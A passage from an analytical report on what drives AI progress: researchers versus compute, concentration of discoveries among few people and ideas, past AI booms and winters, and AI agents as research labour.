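| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

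They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the evidence for substitution is less stable than that suggests. With compute prices calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates that researchers and compute are complements. That estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is also compatible with a σ of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out 1 either.

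The full-size experiments version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on the report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments is therefore the same for every company and year in their data. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. A fixed ratio would cause no trouble, even if it were 9:1 instead of 1:3, because it would affect every observation equally.

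Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. If the version based on total research compute were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed drastically. The alternative, however, relies even more heavily on the assumed ratio. Whitfill and Wu list other limits, including the small number of firms, rough estimates of pay, and headcounts that mix researchers with other staff. Cunningham and colleagues also call the findings inconclusive.

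The answer affects whether AI could speed up its own development. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, better software alone could cause explosive growth only if β in the idea production function were negative. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances, so even a constant number of human researchers could produce accelerating progress. They consider this fairly implausible. A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

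### The case for compute

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for the importance of compute in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but that simpler methods that could use more compute eventually outperformed those programs.

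Measurements of model performance support Sutton. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which compute explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) likewise attributes much of AI's progress to growth in compute. These findings concern capability, though, and researchers still had to invent the general methods that Sutton recommends.

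The strongest evidence that compute matters for efficiency gains is how labs spend their money. They could hire many more researchers with what they spend on experiments, but they choose not to. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some ideas help only in large models, so small tests may miss them. If so, a lab with brilliant staff but few chips would struggle to find the methods that matter most for frontier models.

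### The case for researchers

Researchers choose which experiments to run, and one who can predict from a small test how a method will work in a large model saves compute on every later project. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a team that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, so it can run a thousand times as many. If researchers keep getting better at this, they can make up for a shortage of chips even when they don't have enough to run full-size experiments.

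Douglas and Verstyuk argue that researchers deserve more attention because, with an elasticity of 0.8, a 10% increase in staff raises output by about 8%. They expect staff growth to matter more as chip improvements slow. An elasticity of 0.8 is probably too high for frontier labs, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. If researchers and compute are complements, the input that grows more slowly limits how much the other adds to output. Total compute has grown faster than staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so researchers could become the scarce input even though they account for less of the budget.

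That conclusion reverses if research depends on full-size experiments, because larger models use up the extra compute. There is strong evidence that compute has been a main driver of capability. If the 90 per cent estimate is about right, the labs' budgets suggest that experimental compute matters at least as much as researchers for algorithmic efficiency. How far compute and researchers can replace each other is unknown.

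### Experiments that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial like the one Ho and Whitfill suggested, but in which a lab would randomly vary each team's staff as well as its experimental compute, so that the two no longer rise together. The lab could give every team the same goal, such as reaching a fixed score with as little training compute as possible, and compare how much compute each team saved. It would have to stop teams from sharing their discoveries, because otherwise a team with few chips would benefit from experiments that others had run.

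Such trials would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI systems. However, the results might not apply to people, because people and AI systems have different strengths.

The cheapest proposed option is a survey in which labs would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would help estimate the elasticities, but managers already set budgets based on the same beliefs, so a survey could repeat their mistakes.

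Doubling an input would reveal little about σ. In the table for the invented lab, twice as many researchers produce 1.33 times the research if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times if it is 2, and a manager's guess could easily miss that difference. Ten times as many researchers produce 1.8 times the research if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if it is 2. A survey or trial would therefore need to include very large changes in an input, which is easier with compute than with researchers.

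In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. This could increase its compute much faster than it could train new staff. If Anthropic published how much of the added compute it used for experiments and how quickly its training methods improved afterwards, outsiders could see how extra compute affects the progress of a research staff of nearly the same size.

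## How much depends on a few researchers and a few ideas

A headcount gives every researcher the same weight. Suppose 10 people in a lab of 100 each contribute 10 units of progress a year and the other 90 contribute 1 unit each. If the lab hires another 100 people who each contribute 1 unit, its headcount doubles but its progress rises by only 53 per cent. If the 10 most productive people leave instead, headcount falls by a tenth and progress falls by more than half.

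### Papers, citations and adopted methods

The oldest evidence of such inequality comes from the American statistician Alfred Lotka. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) describes how, in 1926, he counted the papers listed under each name in a ten-year index of chemistry research, crediting joint papers only to the senior author. He found that the number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one. Under this rule, now called Lotka's law, about 608 of every 1,000 authors write one paper, 152 write two, 68 write three and 38 write four.

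*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) applied Lotka's law to AI papers from 2008 to 2017. It concludes that the law holds, but the paper's own statistical test rejects it. With its usual exponent of 2, the law predicts that 61 per cent of authors have a single paper, while the actual share was 81 per cent. An exponent of 2.84 fits much better. The 435 authors with five or more papers, under 2 per cent of the total, had about a tenth of all author credits.

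These figures probably exaggerate the share of one-time authors. Ahmad and colleagues searched for the term "artificial intelligence", which many machine learning papers never use, so a prolific researcher could appear only once. A growing field also has many newcomers who have not had time to write a second paper.

Citation counts partly reflect the importance of papers. *Who is leading in AI* counted citations per author at large companies from 2010 to mid-2023 and found a yearly average of 96 at OpenAI, 47 at DeepMind and 26 at Microsoft. A single paper can dominate such figures. The database had wrongly credited OpenAI with a paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky built in 2012. That paper had 18,199 citations. The 163 genuine OpenAI papers had roughly 20,000 in total, though that count covers only the first four years after each paper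 appeared.

The same study also listed 26 company innovations used in the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Google, excluding DeepMind, originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models used Google's innovations 55 times in total, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, wrote or co-wrote six papers that account for nine of the 26 innovations on the list. He was the sole author of two of those papers. The count overstates his share somewhat, because the list divides the original Transformer paper, which had eight authors, into three innovations and leaves out methods that came only from universities, such as the widely used Adam optimiser.

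### Which training methods made the difference

Progress can also depend on a few ideas, no matter how many people contribute to it. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible.

They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

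| Change | Purpose of the component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Represents the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | Transforms values within each layer | 1.17-fold |
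| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Simplifies normalisation | 1.09-fold |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Set the size of the adjustments over time | Under 1.05-fold |

They added other research's estimate of a twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Their main total excludes better data and better ways of splitting text into units because the estimates were too uncertain.

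When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, the compute needed rose only 1.33-fold. It would have risen 3.55-fold if the savings had multiplied, as earlier studies assumed. The size of the gap is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a 2.7-fold increase. An old component may work worse among modern ones than in its original design, which would make its replacement look too valuable.

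They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes and measured how prediction error above an unavoidable minimum fell as compute C increased. This excess error was proportional to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute the Transformer uses grows about 2.4-fold.

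The advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. By contrast, Transformers with and without the later improvements had almost the same exponent, so those improvements save about the same proportion at any scale.

The other change that matters more at large scale is a new balance between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the saving, instead of training models both ways.

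The next table gives their estimates for the compute budgets of 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares use logarithms.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the total gain could be about 20-fold. Developers with small budgets therefore gained far less from the same discoveries.

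These results make it harder to compare progress with the number of researchers. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as companies spend more on training, even if nobody has a new idea. Part of the efficiency growth measured after 2017 therefore comes from one discovery, the Transformer, and anyone who divides that growth by the growth in research staff credits later researchers with work they did not do.

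The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers would appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. The same series would show an initial twofold gain and no further improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers.

### Objections to the experiments

The 2023 figures are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10^17 operations, so they extended their curves to budgets about 65,000 times larger. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two main changes still accounted for most of it. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTMs and that many developers may never have followed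 Kaplan's recipe.

Their total of 3,360-fold is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' estimate unexplained. If research effort triples each year, efficiency growing 2.1-fold a year gives an r of about 0.7.

Better data could explain much of the missing factor. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that combined seven publicly known training recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

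This fits the finding that most post-2017 changes to models saved little, but it adds a large source of progress that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. One limit of the experiment is that filtering data may help small models more than large ones. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the reported joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years.

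Another objection is that mixture-of-experts models may deserve more credit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which their advantage is sevenfold for a budget of 10^22 operations and grows with scale. Using seven instead of two would raise the total gain to about 11,800-fold and reduce the Transformer's share from 72 to 63 per cent. Progress would then depend on three main ideas rather than two, which is still very few.

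The pattern may have changed since 2023, when the study's period ends. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) mentions newer changes such as DeepSeek's redesigned attention mechanism and the Muon optimiser. The study also excludes reinforcement learning, which has contributed much of the recent progress.

### The best of N attempts

If progress depends on a few exceptional results, the value of adding researchers depends on how common such results are. Suppose a field makes N attempts at a new method each year and keeps only the best. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy-tailed data, the chance that an attempt is better than x is

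(m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail exponent. The expected number of attempts that beat x is N times this chance. The best result is typically near the level that only one attempt beats, so

N × (m/x)^α = 1, which gives x = m × N^(1/α)

If α is 2, the best result grows with the square root of N, and four times as many attempts double it.

Very good results are much rarer in a thin-tailed distribution. In an exponential distribution, the chance of beating x is e^(−x/s), where s is the average result. The same reasoning gives x = s × ln N, so quadrupling the number of attempts always adds 1.39 × s to x. The table sets m and s to 1.

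| Attempts | Best result, Pareto tail with α = 2 | Best result, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 7.4 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 8.8 |

This also gives a value for λ, the exponent on research effort in the idea production function. If each year's progress is proportional to that year's best result, and the number of attempts is proportional to the number of researchers, λ is 1/α, or 0.5 with the Pareto tail above. With the exponential tail and 1,000 attempts, λ is 1/ln(1,000), or about 0.14. If progress is instead the sum of many moderate improvements, λ is closer to 1.

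Nobody has measured the tail for AI research. Lotka's exponent describes the number of authors with exactly n papers, so the tail exponent for authors with more than n is lower by one. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the tail exponent is 1.84. If the value of ideas had the same tail, four times as many attempts would raise the best result 2.1-fold, but the number of papers someone writes is a poor guide to the value of their best idea. Gundlach and colleagues measured one enormous gain and several small ones, which suggests a heavy tail, though these gains come from a short list of methods that had already succeeded.

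The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that newcomers' attempts are as good as anyone else's. If ten labs test the same fashionable idea, that is closer to one attempt than ten.

### What companies pay

Differences in pay show how unequal companies believe researchers to be. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Verdict, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Together, the awards were expected to equal 46 per cent of the year's revenue. The average covers all staff, so it doesn't show how pay differs between researchers.

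Offers to individuals are more informative. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though he was describing a competitor. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years after he turned down roughly half that amount.

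Such an offer can make sense for a lab with a large budget, even if the researcher is only slightly better than the next candidate. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, someone who makes its use of compute 1 per cent more efficient saves it $100 million a year, more than the $62.5 million a year that Deitke's reported offer would cost.

Bidding between rivals raises pay further. Deitke's second offer was double the first, though his likely contribution had not doubled. A company may also pay to keep someone from working for a competitor, which does nothing for the field as a whole.

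Some of the money pays for knowledge of a previous employer's secrets. A researcher who knows which experiments failed there can save the new employer from repeating them. This is valuable to the new employer, but it spreads an existing discovery rather than producing a new one, and the company benefits from it only once.

Employers can also pay one person for a team's work. An outsider cannot easily tell which of the Transformer paper's eight authors were essential, or how much they relied on engineers not named on it.

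In other cases, researchers contribute more than their pay suggests. Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built products on it without paying the inventors. Researchers outside the richest companies also make important discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites DeepSeek's new attention and reinforcement learning methods as signs of great research taste at a lab with relatively little compute. High pay is therefore good evidence that companies consider some researchers unusually valuable, but it doesn't reliably measure how much more those researchers discover.

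### Discoveries made more than once

If several people made the same discovery independently, none of them was indispensable to it. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. It also happened in AI in the mid-1980s, when David Parker, Yann LeCun, and a team of David Rumelhart, Hinton, and Ronald Williams separately developed versions of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks.

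*Who is leading in AI* had trouble identifying the origin of some innovations because several papers had introduced similar ideas. One was normalising before each layer, which gave the largest saving in Gundlach and colleagues' component tests. Different papers credit different sources for it, and *Who is leading in AI* chose the earliest use found in a Transformer.

Lists of repeated discoveries leave out ideas that only one person had, so they cannot show how common repetition is. The repeated discoveries may also not be fully independent, since researchers who read the same papers can reach the same next step.

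Forethought argues that somebody would have found the Transformer anyway, because as training budgets grew, even a badly built version would have beaten the best LSTM by a wide margin. This is plausible for ideas whose benefit grows with scale, but less so for ideas whose benefit stays small enough to be hard to distinguish from the effects of tuning.

Individual researchers may speed up a discovery that others would eventually have made. Suppose a team finds a method that triples efficiency two years before anyone else would have. The team's work gives the field two years of tripled efficiency, but no advantage after that. Individuals could therefore matter a great deal in a race between companies and much less over a decade.

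### Reading a fall in average productivity

When researchers contribute unequally, average productivity can fall as a field grows, even if ideas are no harder to find. Suppose a field has 100 leading researchers, who each contribute 10 units of progress a year, and 100 others, who contribute 1 unit each. The average is 5.5. If 1,400 more researchers join who also contribute 1 unit each, total progress rises from 1,100 to 2,500 units a year, but the average falls to about 1.6 although no one has become less productive.

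Papers with no author qualified to review had a low acceptance rate at ICLR 2026, which suggests that newcomers to AI research may be less productive. But the frontier labs can choose from a large pool of experienced applicants, so their newest researchers may be as good as their first ones.

Tracking the same researchers over time would help separate the two explanations. If ideas are getting harder to find, established researchers should also achieve less each year. If only the mix of researchers has changed, established researchers should achieve as much as before while the average across all researchers falls. Age and promotion into management would complicate the comparison.

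Bloom and colleagues in effect weight researchers by their pay. This corrects for new recruits being weaker only if pay matches contribution, which is unlikely when employers are bidding against each other for researchers.

Average productivity can fall even if newcomers are as able as existing researchers. In the Pareto example, progress depends only on the best attempt. Four times as many researchers double the best result, so progress per researcher halves.

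Large discoveries are also too rare for a few years of data to show whether they are running out. The two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' estimate date from 2017 and 2022. An analyst who measured only new methods from the years between would have found small gains from a rapidly growing workforce, and could easily have concluded that large discoveries were running out.

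## Research effort and progress in earlier booms and winters

Before the present boom, funding for AI rose and fell while computers kept improving, so this history could help separate the effect of research effort from that of compute. If progress depends mainly on research effort, it should have sped up in the booms and slowed in the AI winters, the periods of pessimism and scarce funding.

### Defence money and the first cutbacks

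The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. Funding grew after 1962, when the US defence research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, opened a computing office. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), AI research received about a third of one project's $2.3 million annual budget, or roughly $770,000.

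The first cutbacks came in machine translation. A US scientific panel called ALPAC published a damning report in 1966, and American funding for the field largely ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised much of AI in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* argues that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. In the United States, DARPA moved money from robotics to work with military uses. It also ended a speech recognition programme that had cost $3 million a year for five years.

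Sources disagree about how deep the American cuts went. Wikipedia lists general DARPA cutbacks to academic AI in 1973–74, but the National Research Council found that funding for the three leading universities hardly fell as DARPA tightened its oversight. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership therefore doubled about every 3.3 years, not much slower than the growth in NeurIPS submissions since 2015. Many members were not researchers, so membership measures interest as well as effort, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a shrinking field. The 1970s are therefore a poor test of how progress changes when research effort falls.

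### The expert systems boom and its collapse

In the 1980s much of the money went into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. An early one, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for AI. EPFL gives the project's budget only as "billions" and says it inspired the US Strategic Computing programme of 1983. DARPA committed $1 billion to that programme over ten years.

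US federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Three quarters of the increase went to applied research, including systems to assist pilots and drive army vehicles. Companies also invested heavily, but many found that a small change in knowledge or practice made an expert system obsolete. The market for the expensive specialised computers that ran these systems collapsed in 1987. Strategic Computing fell short of its promises and faded away in the early 1990s, according to War on the Rocks, and Japan abandoned its project's original goals.

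Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* calls the downturn after the 1980s boom the real AI winter. Combined attendance at AI conferences, including AAAI's, fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Other measures of effort fell less or kept rising.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| US federal funding for AI research | $106 million (1984) | $274 million (1988) |
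| DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research | $35 million (1991) | $22 million (1996) |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 90 (1987) | 158 (1993) |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 158 (1993) | 152 (2000) |
| AI-related patents issued in the US | about 100 (1985) | over 900 (1996) |

None of these series counts researchers. Communications of the ACM reports no evidence that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers, although scarcer grants reduced opportunities for students and postdocs. Attendance may also have fallen because companies lost interest in expert systems, which would make the drop in research look larger than it was. The patent figures make the drop look smaller than it was, because the US patent office changed its rules on patenting algorithms.

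NeurIPS accepted between 150 and 152 papers in every year from 1995 to 2000, according to Paper Copilot. Research effort is unlikely to have been that steady, so the organisers were probably filling a fixed number of places, and the flat counts may not mean that the field was stagnant. Submissions would be a better guide, but the submission series starts in 2001, with 650.

### Progress during the winter

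Speech recognition kept improving through the 1990s. Researchers usually measure this progress by error rate, but they tested early systems in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. Vocabulary size is a cruder measure that covers a longer period. The figures below, from the National Research Council, follow the work of James and Janet Baker, who developed a speech program at IBM and later founded Dragon Systems.

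| Date | Vocabulary | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 1,000 words | Took about an hour to decode a sentence |
| 1988 | 8,000 words | Required pauses between words |
| 1990 | 5,000 words | Continuous speech, demonstration only |
| 1997 | 23,000 words | Continuous speech, sold to the public |

The vocabulary of continuous speech recognition systems grew 4.6-fold between 1990 and 1997, doubling about every three years, while conference attendance was falling.

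Chess programs also improved, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Douglas and Verstyuk include chess ratings in their long-run comparison and say the winters do not look like outliers. However, they have only one observation per decade before 2000, so a winter could fall between two observations. *Artificial Intelligence*, a defence of federal research funding, reports that a computer from Carnegie Mellon University steered a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Washington to San Diego.

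Several ideas behind modern AI also date from these years. After backpropagation revived interest in neural networks in the mid-1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train networks that read handwritten digits. By the late 1990s, banks were using such networks to read cheques. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. Anyone judging progress in 2000 by products or benchmark scores would have given these ideas little weight.

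### Did progress follow total effort?

In the idea production function, a fall in effort slows progress but does not stop it, so continued progress in a winter is consistent with the view that progress follows effort. DARPA's information sciences budget fell by 37 per cent between 1991 and 1996. If all effort had fallen that much, the growth rate of the technology would at first have dropped by 37 per cent with λ at 1, or by 21 per cent with λ at 0.5. A measure that used to double every three years would then have doubled every 4.8 or 3.8 years, and four vocabulary figures are not enough to detect that slowdown.

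Total research effort probably fell less than the public budget, because companies also funded research. IBM paid for Deep Blue, and Dragon combined government contracts with commercial income.

Delays between research and its results weaken the test further. The Bakers developed their statistical method at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s with DARPA funding, but their continuous-speech product didn't reach the public until 1997. Some of the progress during the winter therefore came from effort made two decades earlier.

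### Did ideas have to wait for hardware?

Speech recognition offers a rough check on the view that progress follows compute. If a sentence takes five seconds to say, the IBM program that needed an hour per sentence would have to run 720 times faster to keep up with the speaker. If computing power for a given price doubles every two years, that takes 19 years. Starting from the late 1970s, the program would have been fast enough in the second half of the 1990s, when Dragon released its product. The Bakers began work on the product after realising in late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be powerful enough.

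The match is partly luck, because the calculation compares a mainframe with a personal computer and ignores the 23-fold increase in vocabulary. But it shows that a good method can remain impractical for two decades until hardware becomes affordable. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of Strategic Computing, suggests that many of the programme's goals failed because they were similarly premature. The cost of machines also held back ordinary research. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes how DARPA's AI researchers needed expensive computers to continue their work, and how an attempt to reduce the cost had mixed results.

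Hardware cannot explain which methods succeeded, however. In the 1970s most speech researchers tried to give programs information about grammar, the speaker and the subject of conversation. The Bakers instead relied on the probability that certain sounds and words follow each other. Their program soon outperformed its rivals, although everyone had access to similar computers.

This supports the third explanation, that progress depends on which approach receives the effort. It also helps explain the 1980s boom. Funding rose quickly, but much of it went into hand-written rules, which were useful in narrow fields and hard to extend. Estimates from the 1990s put more than 12,000 expert systems in use, so the money was not simply wasted, but it contributed little to the methods that later became dominant.

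*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, by Alspector and Dietterich, describes the agency's support for alternatives, including both statistical speech recognition and neural networks. In 1988 DARPA proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years, according to *Military Funding*, an account hosted by Swarthmore College. That would have been about $49 million a year, more than the $36 million DARPA spent on all basic AI research in 1988. The proposal doesn't show how much DARPA actually spent, but if it spent much of this money, the long wait until 2012 would suggest that funding the right approach was not enough without better hardware.

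### The small group behind AlexNet

In the 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other statistical methods to deep neural networks, which have many layers. They had known about deep networks for decades but widely considered them impractical to compute and theoretically inelegant. A small group including Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep network, in the ImageNet competition. With five guesses per image, it missed the right answer in 15.3 per cent of cases, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

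The total amount of research effort does not explain this result well. NeurIPS submissions only doubled between 2001 and 2012, growing much more slowly than in the following decade, and most of the researchers who submitted papers were working on other topics. Three people at one university then made the advance that redirected the field, but they depended on the work of many others, including the engineers who developed graphics chips and the people who labelled more than a million training images.

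Compute explains the timing better. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained AlexNet for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. If the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, and 2012. At that rate, hardware bought for the same money in 1986 would have needed more than a century to do the training. The large collection of labelled images used to train AlexNet was just as necessary, and none of that size had existed for most of the period, so chips alone cannot explain the delay.

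But the other competitors had the same images and could have bought the same graphics cards. They lost because they used different methods, which fits the third explanation. The most plausible account combines the last two explanations: neural networks could win only once the hardware and data were good enough, and the researchers who had chosen to work on them were ready when that happened.

It is less clear how much the field owed to the group's persistence. Backpropagation was in the textbooks, so others might have tried it on graphics cards a few years later. The case is also chosen in hindsight, and a fair test of persistence would have to include the other small groups that surely persisted with unpopular methods that never succeeded.

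### Researchers who stayed with their subject

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how a much larger group responded to AlexNet. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, tracking their papers at those conferences until 2022. For each year, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of their earlier ones to produce a persistence score from 0 to 100. Someone who applied deep learning to a problem they had previously studied by other means would count as having moved.

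Bao and colleagues then compared each researcher with themselves over time, allowing for general changes from year to year, the researcher's previous results and their co-authors. Before 2013, persistence had no detectable link with citations. After that, a persistence score ten points higher went with 0.28 more papers a year, but also with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference that year. Researchers therefore published less when they moved further from their old work, but their papers received more citations.

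The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and grew to 2.8 points by 2022. Part of it reflects the declining popularity of older topics, since the penalty shrank by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic. Researchers who had published a lot were also less likely to move, perhaps because they had more past work to leave behind.

The study does not establish that persistence caused the lower citations. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Fashionable work also attracts more citations, and reviewers' preferences changed along with the field. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the persistent researchers scored higher.

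The study is also consistent with the success of the group behind AlexNet, who had been persistent themselves. Persistence helped researchers who happened to be working on the method that succeeded. Those whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2013 and had slightly less need to change.

These results do bear on how to measure effort. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them working on neural networks, and another 450 switch to neural networks. Effort on neural networks has grown tenfold, but the field is the same size. If the new approach is better, an analyst who counts everyone will conclude that research productivity has jumped. This could affect Erdil and colleagues' estimate of r for computer vision, which starts in 2012. Their count of computer vision authors would not rise when researchers already in the field changed methods, so r could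 be too high.

### What so few episodes can settle

The period contains at most two winters, and the first may have been confined to a few prominent laboratories. Two booms and two winters are too few to separate the effects of effort, compute, data, choice of approach and delays of up to twenty years, or to estimate λ, β or r.

The records are weak even for the best-known programme, Strategic Computing. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of it, *Strategic Computing*, but withdrew funding before they had finished and never gave them complete access to its files. Garvey (2018) points out in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI insiders wrote most histories of the field, usually from an American perspective. These histories tend to focus on the leading American laboratories, where cuts in defence funding hurt most.

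The evidence shows that AI did not stop advancing every time funding fell, and that a large increase in spending can produce little of lasting use if most of it goes to the wrong methods. It does not show that effort is unimportant, because nobody knows how much faster AI would have advanced in the 1990s with more researchers.

NeurIPS papers are available back to 1987, so researchers could get better data on effort by sorting the papers by method and counting the different people who worked on each method. This would show how small the neural network group was and whether its results kept pace with its size.

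## Counting AI systems as research labour

In the earlier booms, people did AI research and used computers to run their experiments. At the frontier labs, AI agents now do part of the researchers' work. An agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the results and continue through many steps by itself. A lab can get more of this labour by adding compute instead of hiring, so its research effort can grow while its headcount stays the same.

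*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human labour. Suppose a lab has 99 researchers, plus agents that do the work of one more. If the agents' work grows tenfold each year and the lab hires nobody, total effort rises by 9 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second and about 450 per cent in the third, while the headcount stays at 99.

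The example treats agents and people as interchangeable. In practice, the hard part is deciding how much human research an agent's work is worth.

### What the labs report

Anthropic reported in its stock market filing, according to Mint, that its Claude models wrote 90 per cent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also keeps an index of the research work that Claude leads, which depends on someone's judgement of who led each piece. All these figures come from Anthropic, which wants to impress investors. Zvi interprets the filing to mean that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

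OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), put agents' total running time below researchers' total working time until June, and at 3.1 times as much by mid-August. By autumn, agents were running for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of work done, because eight hours spent on a failed approach also count as an agent day.

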